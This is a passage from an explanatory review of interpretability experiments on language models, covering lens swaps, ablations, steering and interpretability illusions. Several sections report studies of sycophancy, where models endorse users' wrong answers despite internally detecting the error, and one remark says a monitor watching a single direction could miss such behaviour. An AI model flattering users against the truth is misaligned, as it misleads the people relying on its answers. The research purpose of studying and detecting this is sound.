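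The last row shows a test of how the remainder affects the answer. Later layers might detect the new concept in the remainder and write it along the lens directions, which the model then uses to compute the answer. To block this, the team held the intermediate's J-space coordinates at their values from the normal run, and the success rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent. They conclude that the remainder acts mostly through the J-space.

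However, holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in place. If the remainder has changed from China to France while the J-space still indicates China, the model receives conflicting signals. The 6 per cent result shows that the model usually follows the J-space in such a conflict, but the remainder might have more effect if the J-space held no country at all.

### One country, several questions

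In a two-hop prompt, the model has to infer the intermediate entity. The earlier swap of France for China used one-step prompts, which name the country.

Gurnee and colleagues ran the wider version of that test on countries, months, animals and number words, with four members of each category and four types of question. Each category had 48 trials, one for each of the 12 ordered pairs of members with each type of question. Swaps succeeded in 76 of the 192 trials overall, but the success rate varied widely by category. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none. The other 34 successes came from the 96 trials on months and animals, and animal swaps rarely worked.

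The country result is strong evidence that several kinds of lookup can use the same direction. If the model had a separate copy of the country for each question, each with its own direction, the same swap would not have changed them all. But the experiment covered only four countries, so it is better evidence that the result holds across questions than across countries. The team also changed every position, so the result doesn't test the claim from causal tracing that the lookup happens at the last token of the subject's name.

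### Why many swaps failed

When a swap failed, the model usually gave its original answer, and the answer the swap was expected to produce often appeared lower in the model's ranking. This suggests that the failed swaps moved the model toward the expected answer, but not enough to change its output. If they had only damaged the model, it would more often have produced an unrelated word.

Doubling the strength of the exchange raised the total from 76 successes to 101. However, a doubled exchange does more than swap the two countries' strengths. In the earlier example, where France had a strength of 3 and China 0.5, it gives −2 and 5.5 instead of 0.5 and 3. The higher total shows that pushing the activation further in this direction can change more answers, but it is weaker evidence about what the model does on ordinary prompts.

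Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was weakly present. Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely the normal activations aligned with that concept's lens direction, and this alignment predicted success well. It was strongest for countries and weakest for number words. The link between alignment and success makes sense, since a lens swap barely changes an activation in which the original concept is almost absent.

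The team gives two possible explanations for the number words. The model may calculate with small whole numbers outside the J-space. Or it may use the kind of representation the lens is meant to find, but one that doesn't line up with the directions for words such as "three". The arithmetic example fits either explanation. Swapping the computed values 21 and 42 changed the answer, while swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect. Swapping the 7 made the predicted answer more likely, but it didn't become the most likely answer.

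Mismatched directions are a known problem for names that take several tokens. When the model is asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, it outputs "Russian", and swapping the directions for the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" does not change this. Gurnee and colleagues then tried finding a direction for a whole word from the average activation just before the model would output it. Swapping these directions changed the answer to "German". Across 112 pairs of concepts, ordinary lens swaps were significantly less successful for names of several tokens, while whole-word swaps worked about as well for long names as for short ones.

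Number words are single tokens, so their length can't be the problem, but the same alternative could supply a second direction for "three". If swapping directions found this way worked, the lens would have been at fault. If that swap also failed, it would be more likely that the model handles small numbers elsewhere.

Researchers could blame every failed swap on weak alignment and never count one against their hypothesis. They can avoid this by measuring alignment in the normal run, setting a minimum value before any swaps, and counting failures above that minimum as evidence against the hypothesis.

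### From Spanish to French

Alignment cannot explain every case where a swap leaves the output alone. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They set different tasks on each passage and exchanged the passage's language for another one. For a Spanish passage, the results were:

| Task | Normal output | After exchanging Spanish for French |
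|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

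Across eight passages, the model's answers about the language changed to match the swap in essentially every trial, while its continuations of the text and its detection of the foreign sentence hardly changed. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in every kind of task, so a weaker representation in some tasks does not explain the difference. The model can evidently represent "Spanish" in a form that controls its answer to one question but has no visible effect on its answer to another.

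The team interprets this as a difference between flexible and automatic processing. To name an author, the model has to apply an arbitrary operation to the language. Continuing Spanish text is routine, and the model may do it from the words and grammar alone.

The experiment supports this only to a limited extent, because the swap covered only the question's tokens. The activations at the passage's words stayed intact, and later layers could still use them. A representation of "Spanish" at those positions might have influenced the continuation.

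A similar experiment on line lengths applied the swap at every position. When Sonnet 4.5 continued passages with a fixed line width, exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. But the lens had shown almost no numbers during that task, so there was little to swap. When the team asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65".

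Together, the experiments make it plausible that routine text production doesn't depend on these named concepts. Neither is conclusive, because one left the passage untouched and the other had little to swap.

### What survives when the directions are removed

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a degradation test on the same directions. At each position, across a band of layers, they removed the activation's components along the ten lens directions where it was strongest. They left the directions for the ten most likely next tokens in the normal run intact to avoid deleting the answer itself. The light, medium and heavy versions of the test covered different ranges of layers.

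Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-hop prompts from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Ordinary text prediction changed much less. The model also kept nearly all of its performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on a task that requires copying answers from a passage. Performance on grade-school arithmetic problems fell far less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

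The evidence on one-step recall is less clear. The team lists it among the tasks that can proceed without the J-space, and the MMLU results support this. But on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, ablation brought Sonnet 4.5's score well below that of the smaller, unablated Haiku 4.5. One possible reason is that MMLU is multiple-choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer, while TriviaQA requires the model to produce it. Trivia questions also often describe their subject without naming it, which adds a hidden step.

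If one-step recall can do without these directions, it may seem odd that exchanging France for China changes the answers to one-step questions so reliably. Parallel routes would explain both results. Suppose that one route reads the country from its lens direction and adds 4 to the logit of the matching capital. A second route ignores that direction, perhaps working from the rest of the activation at the word "France", and adds 3 to "Paris". With these invented numbers:

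| Intervention | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Beijing" | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | Paris |
| Remove the France direction | 3 | 0 | Paris |
| Exchange France for China | 3 | 4 | Beijing |

Ablation removes one of two sources that support the same answer, so the model still gives that answer, as happened with the two redundant heads described earlier. The swap makes the sources support different answers, and the stronger one determines the output. A successful swap therefore shows that the lens route can control the output, but not that the route is necessary.

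If the second route added 5 instead of 3, the swap would leave "Paris" ahead by 5 to 4. That resembles the failures described above, in which the original answer stayed first and the predicted one moved up. Doubling the exchange would lower "Paris" to 1 and raise "Beijing" to 8, turning the failure into a success. Because the share of successful swaps depends on how strong the other routes are, it doesn't measure the share of prompts on which the model uses the swapped route.

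With these numbers, the ablation cuts the logit difference between "Paris" and "Beijing" from 7 to 3 but leaves accuracy unchanged, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would miss the effect.

In another experiment, the team removed just one concept's direction. Each of 63 prompts implied a concept without naming it, such as France through croissants and the Louvre. Removing the concept's direction in the early part of the band barely affected the model's ability to name the concept, either because the model has another way to identify it or because later layers restore the direction before the model answers. But when the model had to name something other than the implied concept, the removal raised its failure rate about fivefold. Testing only the easier task would have made the direction look irrelevant, even though it mattered for the harder one.

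Parallel routes also matter for two-hop prompts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) warns that a model may appear to reason in two steps when it has memorised the answer or found a shortcut. If the model had learnt that web-spinning goes with eight legs, it could answer without "spider". The drop to near zero under heavy ablation suggests that shortcuts outside the J-space are seldom enough to answer the 50 prompts.

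However, that ablation removes ten directions at every position, so it may delete "legs" along with "spider". The swap is better evidence that "spider" itself matters. When the swap fails, possible causes include a shortcut and weak alignment.

These swaps were reported without ablation results for the 16 question types, so the parallel-routes explanation remains a hypothesis. An outside team could test it on an open model, using the prompts and lens code that Gurnee and colleagues released. The website Neuronpedia also hosts an interactive version of the lens for open models. Seeing "spider" in another model's lens would replicate only the reading, so the team would have to repeat the swaps to replicate the causal claim. They could then remove the same single direction on the same prompts to test whether the model needs it.

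Earlier work offers some evidence that the effect is not unique to the Jacobian lens. Li and others, cited by Gurnee and colleagues, read the hidden intermediate with the logit lens and redirected answers by patching along the directions they found. In the Claude models, swaps along logit-lens directions succeeded less often than swaps along Jacobian-lens directions, so the size of the effect depends on the choice of direction.

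### When a model has learnt two answers

In the France example, the parallel routes normally agree. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created models whose routes disagree by continuing to train four open models on biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half of them had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as where the person studied. A prompt like "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" then had two learnt answers, and the researchers tried to switch the model from the answer it was more likely to give to the other.

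The source prompt was about a person without conflicting biographies whose university was the answer they wanted. They copied activations at the last token of the prompt, either from one attention layer or from the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the answer they were trying to displace. They also tried setting those heads to zero.

Some of the 30 heads supported both answers. The team therefore repeated the tests with only the specialised heads that supported one answer, which left between 7 and 14 per prompt on average. The table shows how often each intervention switched the answer:

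| Model | Patch the best layer | Patch 30 heads | Zero 30 heads | Patch specialised heads | Zero specialised heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 23.5% | 77.2% | 64.6% | 71.8% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72.6% | 95.9% | 43.2% | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| OPT-2.7B | 64.9% | 98.6% | 47.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6% | 98.4% | 42.5% | 86.7% | 81.7% |

Patching did much better than zeroing with all 30 heads, but the difference nearly disappeared with only the specialised heads. This makes sense if two routes compete, because removing support for one answer then leaves the other with more support. Zeroing heads that support both answers also weakens the new answer. Patching replaces those heads' activations with ones that favour the new answer, which would explain why it worked better with the full set in three of the four models.

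Researchers can therefore predict a specific output from an ablation when they know that the model has also computed a second answer. They couldn't do this in the Dallas example, because removing Texas doesn't steer the model toward "Sacramento".

The patch could also have simply transferred a finished answer, since the source person attended the university that the researchers wanted the model to name. The most effective layers to patch were among the last few, where we would expect to find finished answers. Pham and colleagues have good evidence that these heads help determine which learnt answer the model gives. Their experiment doesn't show where the model stores either biography, or that the heads carry information about the person. They also left the MLP layers largely unexamined.

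The same interventions worked less well on real facts that change over time or are disputed. Matched source prompts were hard to find, so the team copied activations from a second version of each model, trained without the conflicting texts. Patching 30 heads switched 35 to 61 per cent of answers, compared with 68 to 98 per cent for the same method on the fictional biographies. Fewer heads supported only one of the two answers. Real facts appear in many contexts during training, and Pham and colleagues suggest that this leaves the competing answers more entangled than those from two biographies of an invented student.

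## Can behavioural traits be tested as precisely as facts?

A question about a country's capital has one right answer, so a researcher can predict the exact answer, such as "Beijing", before running a swap. Sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth, has no single expected output. A model can be sycophantic by praising a bad poem, withdrawing a correct answer when the user objects, or leaving out a criticism. The trait appears across whole responses, which researchers often score with another language model.

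Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, had GPT-4.1-mini rate responses for sycophancy from 0 to 100. A drop in this score after an intervention, like a drop in accuracy, is weak evidence about what a site carries. The responses may have become shorter, ruder or less coherent rather than more honest.

### Predictions that a trait allows

The simplest remedy is a forced choice. If the user says the answer is B and the model must reply with one letter, the sycophantic answer is a single token that the researcher can specify in advance. The drawback is that a disturbed model picking at random from four letters will say "B" a quarter of the time, compared with the 2 per cent assumed earlier for "Beijing". If the hypothesis gives "B" a probability of 0.7, one success favours the hypothesis by only 0.7 ÷ 0.25 = 2.8 to 1. Four successes on independent questions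 would bring that to about 61 to 1.

For free text, the average score in the source condition can serve as a numerical prediction. Suppose a model's responses average 80 for sycophancy when it is instructed to flatter and 23 when it is instructed to be frank. If a site carries everything that the instruction changes, moving its activations from the frank condition into the flattering one should lower the average to about 23. This is closer to the point predictions that Meehl admired than "the score will fall" is, because a larger sample narrows the range of results consistent with a prediction of 23.

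A trait hypothesis should also hold in both directions. If moving an activation one way makes the model more sycophantic, moving it the other way should make the model less sycophantic, whereas general damage would probably shift the sycophancy score in the same direction both times. Behaviour unrelated to the trait should not change.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, show why the last two conditions matter. They steered an 8-billion-parameter model on a personality test in which each item describes a situation and offers choices that reflect more or less of a trait. One method adds or subtracts a vector, the average difference between activations for high-trait and low-trait text. For extraversion, the unsteered model chose the high-trait option in 45 per cent of its valid answers. Subtracting the vector lowered this to 14 per cent, but adding it also lowered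 it, to 30 per cent, so a researcher who had tried only subtraction would have reported a success.

The same method raised the neuroticism score from 21 to 93 per cent, even though the model gave fewer valid, high-neuroticism answers. The score counts only valid answers, and their share fell from 96 to 14 per cent. Multiplying the two figures shows that valid, high-neuroticism answers fell by about a third, from about 20 per cent of all items before steering to 13 per cent after it.

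Zhang and colleagues got better results by steering single features from a sparse autoencoder. Neuroticism moved to 44 per cent in one direction and 10 per cent in the other, with at least 94 per cent of answers valid. Openness barely moved from its baseline of 52 per cent, scoring 54 and 52 per cent. Steering adds a chosen amount of a vector, whereas a degradation test removes a value and a swap imports one from another run.

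### Moving a user's opinion

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used forced choices to study sycophancy. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, either alone or with a user's opinion that was always wrong, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average the models chose the user's letter 63.7 per cent of the time, with a range from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

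The team then patched activations between the two kinds of prompt in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Patching the activation from the plain prompt into the run with the opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36 per cent (the wording doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points) and raised accuracy. The reverse patch raised Llama's sycophancy to 47 per cent and lowered accuracy.

The second swap tests a more specific prediction than the first. The plain prompt mentions no opinion, so nothing in it favours "B" over the other two wrong letters, but after the swap the model should choose "B" because the source prompt named it. In the first swap, any disturbance that moved the model off the user's letter would reduce sycophancy. The rise in accuracy is more informative, since a disturbed model would still have to find the right letter among the remaining three.

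The choice of layer makes the result much less informative. Wang and colleagues patched the layer where the logit lens showed the largest difference between the two prompts' output distributions. They report this as layer 32 (the last layer) for Llama and layer 27 for Qwen, but elsewhere they put Llama's peak at around layer 23. Their measurements show Llama's preference shifting towards the user's letter by about layer 19. At any of these later layers, the activation may simply hold the letter the model is about to output.

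The predicted output is also the source prompt's answer, as in the swap from "The capital of China is". The experiment shows that late activations determine the model's choice in both directions, but not that the model used the user's opinion at that site to override what it had learnt.

In the same study, claims of expertise, from beginner to professor, changed the sycophancy rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. Wang and colleagues conclude from overlapping clusters of activations that the models do not encode expertise, but overlap in a two-dimensional plot is only weak evidence for that. Swapping activations between a professor and a beginner who hold the same opinion would be a useful control, because it should not change the answer letter. If the letter did change, the patching itself would be disturbing the model.

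### Repeat or switch

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closer to the precision of the factual swaps. The prompt gives the model a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and states that the latest outcome made the model either happy or sad. It then asks the model to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and reply with one letter. Without intervention, the model answers "A" when told it is happy and "B" when told it is sad.

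The Jacobian lens shows words such as "repeat" and "continuation" at the end of the happy prompt, and "switch" and "change" at the end of the sad one. Gurnee and colleagues replaced each prompt's strategy directions with the other's. The model then produced "B" for the happy prompt and "A" for the sad one.

This swap has an exact predicted result, and testing it in both directions helps rule out other explanations. An intervention that only made the model favour "B" would have changed its answer on the happy prompt but not on the other one. But a model reduced to guessing would still give both predicted letters one time in four, so a single pair of prompts is modest evidence.

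The directions correspond to words for strategies, so the intervention is less likely to just copy an answer letter than in the opinion experiment. It still could, because "repeat" always goes with "A" here and "switch" with "B". Testing a history that ends in B would distinguish the two explanations. Replacing "repeat" with "switch" should then change the answer from "B" to "A", but the answer would stay "B" if the "switch" direction encoded that letter.

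The experiment tests whether the model repeats an action on a single prompt, whereas a trait is supposed to persist across many. It still shows how to make a behavioural hypothesis precise by finding a situation in which the internal state and one known fact, here the previous choice, together determine the next token.

### One word of persona

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, changed a single word in the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before the user's message. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer about 14,000 MMLU questions under 16 identities, including "good student", "bad student" and "Asian student". For each of ten pairs of identities, they selected the questions the model got right under the first identity and wrong under the second. They then copied activations from the first run into the second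 and measured how much the correct letter's score rose relative to the average of the four options.

Patching the early MLP layers and the middle attention layers produced the largest gains. In the first MLP layer, patching only the identity word had nearly the same effect as patching every position. Poonia and Jain infer that early MLP layers turn the identity word into a richer representation of the persona, which the middle attention layers use to shape the answer.

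The procedure is a swap, since the source supplies a meaningful alternative and every selected question has a specific letter that the patch should restore. But the researchers used it mainly to rank layers by importance, as in a noise-and-restore test, and they patched in only one direction. The location is also less surprising than it sounds, because the two runs differ in the first layer almost entirely at the identity word, so patching there is close to replacing the word itself.

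How much persona there was to move is a more serious concern. The negative identities gave the correct answer a probability only 0.27 percentage points lower than the positive ones did, on average. That difference was highly significant, as Meehl would have expected with so many questions. These are the counts for one pair:

| | "Bad student" right | "Bad student" wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Good student" right | 6,834 | 272 |
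| "Good student" wrong | 245 | 6,691 |

The model scored 50.6 per cent when prompted as a good student and 50.4 per cent as a bad student. Changing that one word changed whether it answered correctly on 517 questions, with almost as many gains as losses. Any small change to the prompt could probably have changed the result on most of these questions. If the researchers had patched the bad student's activations into the good student's run on only the 245 questions that the bad student alone got right, the "bad" persona would have appeared to improve the model's reasoning.

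Poonia and Jain's selection of questions also affects their conclusion about bias. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly as a "helpful assistant", the neutral identity, and incorrectly as the student. Patching in activations from the assistant improved answers given as an Asian or a White student, and they take this as a sign that the patched components had been introducing bias. But on these questions, any patch that carries over the assistant's answer will look like an improvement.

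Adding a third identity, a "sharp" student, would better test whether the site carries the idea of a capable student. The test would use questions that the model answers correctly as both a "good" and a "sharp" student but wrongly as a "bad" one. If the site carries that idea, activations from the "sharp" run should restore the correct letter about as often as those from the "good" run, and more often than those from other identities that also answered correctly. If they don't, the site more likely carries the particular word.

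### Heads for detecting a false claim

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines whether sycophantic models fail to detect a user's error or detect it and agree anyway. In the prompts, the user says "I believe the answer is" followed by a right or wrong answer, then asks "Am I correct?" In twelve open models, Pandey looked for the attention heads whose output differed most between right and wrong opinions, and those whose output differed most between true and false statements presented on their own. Between 40 and 87 per cent of the top heads were the same.

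The main causal test is an ablation, which is a kind of degradation test. Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised the share of wrong opinions that the model endorsed from 28 to 81 per cent. Its accuracy at judging facts barely moved, from 69 to 70 per cent, whereas a model that had simply broken would have lost accuracy too. Zeroing random heads with matched output weights also had a much smaller effect on the balance between agreeing and disagreeing.

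The direction of the effect differed between models. In Qwen3-8B, which initially endorsed every wrong opinion, zeroing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. Its factual accuracy was 50 per cent before and after. If the test had equal numbers of true and false statements, guessing would also score 50 per cent, so the unchanged accuracy would be little evidence of whether the model kept its knowledge. A hypothesis that heads "control deference" is compatible with a rise in one model and a fall in another, so it is much harder to refute than one that predicts the direction of change in each model.

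In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the 57 shared heads with their averages changed agreement by 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. Pandey attributes the lack of a clear effect to redundant pathways. This explanation is plausible given what researchers know about backup components, but it means the ablation can't count as evidence against the hypothesis in large models.

Pandey also ran a swap, copying the shared heads' activations from prompts with a correct opinion into prompts with a wrong one. This recovered 19 per cent of the difference between the two conditions in Mistral-7B and 13 per cent in two versions of Llama 70B, while random heads recovered almost nothing. The heads therefore carry some of what distinguishes a correct opinion from a wrong one. Pandey calls them "causally sufficient", which is a strong term for heads that recovered as little as 13 per cent of the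 difference.

The swap could again be copying the answer rather than transferring a judgement, because the model says "yes" to a correct opinion. Ending the base prompt with "Am I wrong?" would distinguish the two. If the swap transfers the judgement that the user is right, the model should answer "no", whereas a copied answer would still be "yes".

None of these tests fully establishes the claim in the paper's title. The ablation raised Gemma's agreement rate from 28 to 81 per cent, so at least 53 per cent of the prompts must have changed from disagreement to agreement. The ablation is therefore mostly evidence about prompts on which the model normally corrects the user. The claim that a model "agrees anyway" concerns the 28 per cent on which it doesn't correct the user, and the evidence for those prompts comes more from probes and readings of the middle layers.

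### Steering a trait and producing it

If subtracting a trait direction for sycophancy from a model's activations makes the model less sycophantic, that does not prove that the model normally becomes sycophantic by increasing its activation along that direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested this inference for sycophancy and refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found much stronger support for it in refusal.

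The sycophancy direction is the difference between the model's average layer 20 activations over two sets of responses. Both sets answer the same questions, but the model was instructed to be sycophantic in one and not to be in the other.

They then asked which components carry the effect of steering to the output. They treated the network as a graph in which each edge is one component's contribution to another, used gradients to estimate how much every edge mattered, and kept 2,998 of the 70,157 edges from layer 20 onwards. These are the judged scores on 64 questions:

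| Condition | Mean sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 80.2 |
| Steering through the whole network | 38.7 |
| Steering through the selected edges only | 39.4 |
| Steering through random edges only | 79.7 |
| Steering with the selected edges blocked | 80.0 |
| Steering with random edges blocked | 37.0 |

The results give an unusually clear account of how steering works. About 4 per cent of the edges were enough to carry nearly the whole effect, and blocking them eliminated it. Steering took the model most of the way to the score of about 23 that the instruction against sycophancy gave on the same scale.

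To test whether the direction explains the natural difference, they ran a subspace swap on that direction alone. In the sycophantic run, they replaced the activation's coordinate along the direction with its value from the non-sycophantic run on the same question. This moves the coordinate exactly as far as the instruction would have, whereas steering can move it by any amount.

The outcome measure was the model's preference between two stored answers to each question, one sycophantic and one normal. This preference is the average log-probability of the sycophantic answer's tokens minus that of the normal answer's tokens, so a positive number means the model favours the sycophantic answer. The preference was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the other, a natural difference of 0.397. The last column below is calculated from the reported percentages.

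| What the swap replaced at layer 20 | Share of the natural difference removed | Remaining preference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.251 |
| The coordinate along the trait direction | 29.7% | 0.133 |
| Everything except that coordinate | 48.5% | 0.058 |
| The whole activation | 80.8% | −0.070 |

The trait direction accounts for under a third of the difference, and the model still favours the sycophantic answer after the swap. Only replacing the whole activation reverses the preference. Even that doesn't account for the full difference, probably because the team replaced activations only at the response's tokens, so the sycophantic instruction in the prompt could still affect later layers.

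Thirty per cent is a lot for one direction among several thousand and confirms that the direction has a causal role, but it is too little to support the claim that the direction mediates the model's sycophancy as a whole. The shares also can't be added, since each comes from a separate intervention.

The figures of 38.7 and 29.7 per cent overstate the contrast with steering, because one experiment scored free text and the other compared stored answers. In a separate test on 300 questions, the team applied the layer-20 direction only while the model was generating its response, and moved the coordinate by twice the natural gap. That closed 21 per cent of the difference in judged sycophancy. A different direction, applied to the prompt at layer 15, closed 54.5 per cent, and the two together closed 74.9 per cent. These free-text results also give no sign that the layer-20 direction is the main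 route once the response has begun.

They also looked for the edges that produce sycophancy without steering, by comparing the two instructions directly. Ablating a set of 9,776 edges lowered the score from about 82 to 20, so these edges were necessary. But when they kept only those edges intact and gave the rest their values from the non-sycophantic run, the score was just 27. They had to keep 99,979 edges to bring the score close to normal (75, compared with 80.5). The team warns against comparing edge counts between graphs that cover different parts of the network, so these counts don't show that natural sycophancy is 33 times as complex as steering. They do suggest that the small set of edges that carries steering is far from the whole mechanism behind sycophancy.

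One ablation in the study would have misled anyone who judged edges only by the effect of removing them. Removing 50 edges lowered sycophancy from 80 to 46, while removing 50 random edges lowered it to 72. The 50 selected edges accounted for only 8.7 per cent of the natural difference along the trait direction. They clearly matter to the behaviour, but they explain little about how the model sets the coordinate the researchers were studying.

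For refusal, the team ablated a circuit that feeds the refusal direction, and the model's tendency to refuse fell sharply. Restoring the normal coordinate along that direction recovered 94.2 per cent of the lost signal (95 per cent confidence interval 90.7 to 97.6). Nearly all of the ablation's effect on refusal therefore passed through that coordinate, which is a single number at each token of the prompt.

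The scores of 94.2 for refusal and 29.7 for sycophancy come from different kinds of test, so they don't show that refusal is three times as one-dimensional as sycophancy. The refusal test ablated the refusal direction and then restored it, which was likely to repair much of the damage. The sycophancy test swapped between two natural conditions, which could differ in any way the instruction made them differ. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu limit the refusal result to this ablation and to one measurement at the end of the prompt. A swap between a request that the model refuses and a matched one that it answers would give a fairer comparison with sycophancy.

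Both results concern one model, and the sycophancy scores depend on a single automated judge. Still, a monitor that watched only the steering direction could miss a response that became sycophantic by other means, even though engineers had shown that this direction controls the trait.

### Two opinions and four letters

The claim "this direction causes sycophancy" is too vague for a swap to test. The direction might encode how much the model defers to the user, the opinion the user expressed, or the letter of the answer the model is about to give. An invented multiple-choice question about the most common gas in the Earth's atmosphere can separate these possibilities. The user's opinion is wrong in every prompt, and the order of the options changes between the base and source prompts.

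| Prompt | Options | User believes | Instruction | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A. oxygen, B. nitrogen, C. argon, D. carbon dioxide | Oxygen | Agree with the user | A |
| Source with a new opinion | A. carbon dioxide, B. oxygen, C. nitrogen, D. argon | Argon | Agree with the user | D |
| Source with a new instruction | A. carbon dioxide, B. oxygen, C. nitrogen, D. argon | Oxygen | Correct the user | C |

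The researcher replaces the base run's coordinate along the direction with its value from one of the source runs. If the direction encodes the user's opinion, the value from the source with the new opinion should make the model choose argon, which is "C" in the base prompt. If the direction encodes only the degree of deference, that value should change nothing, because the model defers to the user in both runs. In that case, the value from the source with the new instruction should make the model use its own knowledge and choose nitrogen, which is "B".

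| What the direction holds | Answer after the swap from the new opinion | Answer after the swap from the new instruction |
|---|---|---|
| How far the model defers | A | **B** |
| The user's opinion | **C** | A |
| Both of these | **C** | **B** |
| The finished letter | D | C |
| Nothing that the model uses | A | A |

If this direction represents sycophancy as a trait, the swaps should produce the results in the first row. A swap that did nothing would also produce the "A" in that row, so the "A" is evidence for the trait only in combination with the "B". If the swap between opinions produced "C", the direction would represent the user's opinion as well as a willingness to agree with it.

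If the answer stays at "A" after both swaps, the claim isn't yet refuted, because the site might be wrong or other routes might override its effect. The researcher should repeat the swap from the new instruction, this time with the whole activation at the same site. If that produces "B" on most questions and the direction alone does not, then the site carries the model's deference, but not through that direction. The researcher also has to define "most" beforehand. A reasonable rule might be to use 200 questions on which the unaltered model gives all three expected answers, and to give up the claim if the direction produces "B" on fewer than half of those where the whole activation does.

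## What can still mislead when the predicted output appears?

A swap can produce the predicted output through a route that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. This can happen even in a network with only three internal numbers.

### A route that opens only during the swap

Suppose a network takes an input *x*, which is either 1 or −1, and outputs its sign. The network's internal state is (*a*, *b*, *c*). It copies *x* into both *a* and *c*, sets *b* to 0, and outputs the sign of *c* + 3*b*. On ordinary inputs, *c* therefore determines the output, and *a* never affects it.

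A researcher who doesn't know this suspects that the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between the axes for *a* and *b*, carries *x*. The base input is −1 and the source input is 1, so the predicted output is "positive".

1. The base state is (−1, 0, −1) and the source state is (1, 0, 1). They differ by (2, 0, 2).
2. Along the chosen direction, that difference is (2 + 0)/√2 = √2.
3. Adding √2 times the direction to the base state adds (1, 1, 0), which gives (0, 1, −1).
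4. The output is the sign of −1 + 3 = 2, which is positive.

The reverse swap also gives the predicted output, so the swap success rate is 100 per cent, even though *c* has not changed. The inputs give different values of *a*, which has no effect on the output. The swap wrote part of that difference into *b*, which can affect the output but never varies on its own.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). The misleading direction combines a disconnected part, which differs between the inputs but can't affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally stays the same. Their version of the network outputs the number *c* + 2*b* instead of a sign. The swap gives exactly the source's value, so even a precise numerical prediction would come true.

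Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) work through a similar example in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They recommend a natural-pathway check, in which the researcher tests the disconnected and dormant parts separately. If neither has an effect alone, the swap is poor evidence about the unaltered model, however well it controls the output. The check is easy to carry out on the three-number network:

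| What the swap exchanges | State afterwards | *c* + 3*b* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | Negative |
| *a* | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | Negative |
| *b* | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | Negative |
| Both *a* and *b* | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | Negative |
| The direction between *a* and *b* | (0, 1, −1) | 2 | Positive |
| *c* | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | Positive |

Exchanging all of *a* and *b* doesn't change the answer, but exchanging one direction within them flips it. Researchers can look for the same pattern in a real network.

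### The pattern inside GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for it in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. In this task, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the repeated name's position to later heads, which pick the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups, but in earlier work it seemed to contribute almost nothing.

This MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix that turns them into 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the layer's output, so there are many disconnected directions. The team used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one direction in the 3,072 numbers meant to transfer the signal about the name's position. They then removed the part of the direction that the matrix ignores and swapped along the remaining, effective part. For comparison, they learned another direction in the residual stream after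 layer 8.

They measured the percentage of the original logit difference that each swap removed. A figure above 100 per cent means that, on average, the wrong name ended up with a higher logit than the correct one, as predicted.

| What the swap exchanged | Logit difference removed | Swap success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
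| The effective part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The effective part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP results resemble those from the three-number network. Exchanging the whole activation shifted the output slightly toward the original answer, while exchanging one direction within it shifted the output substantially away from it. Most of this second effect vanished without the disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, as we would expect if later heads read it.

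The MLP swap made the predicted name the model's first choice only 4.2 per cent of the time. This is evidence of a dormant route, but not an example of a highly successful swap misleading anyone.

### What the reply disputes

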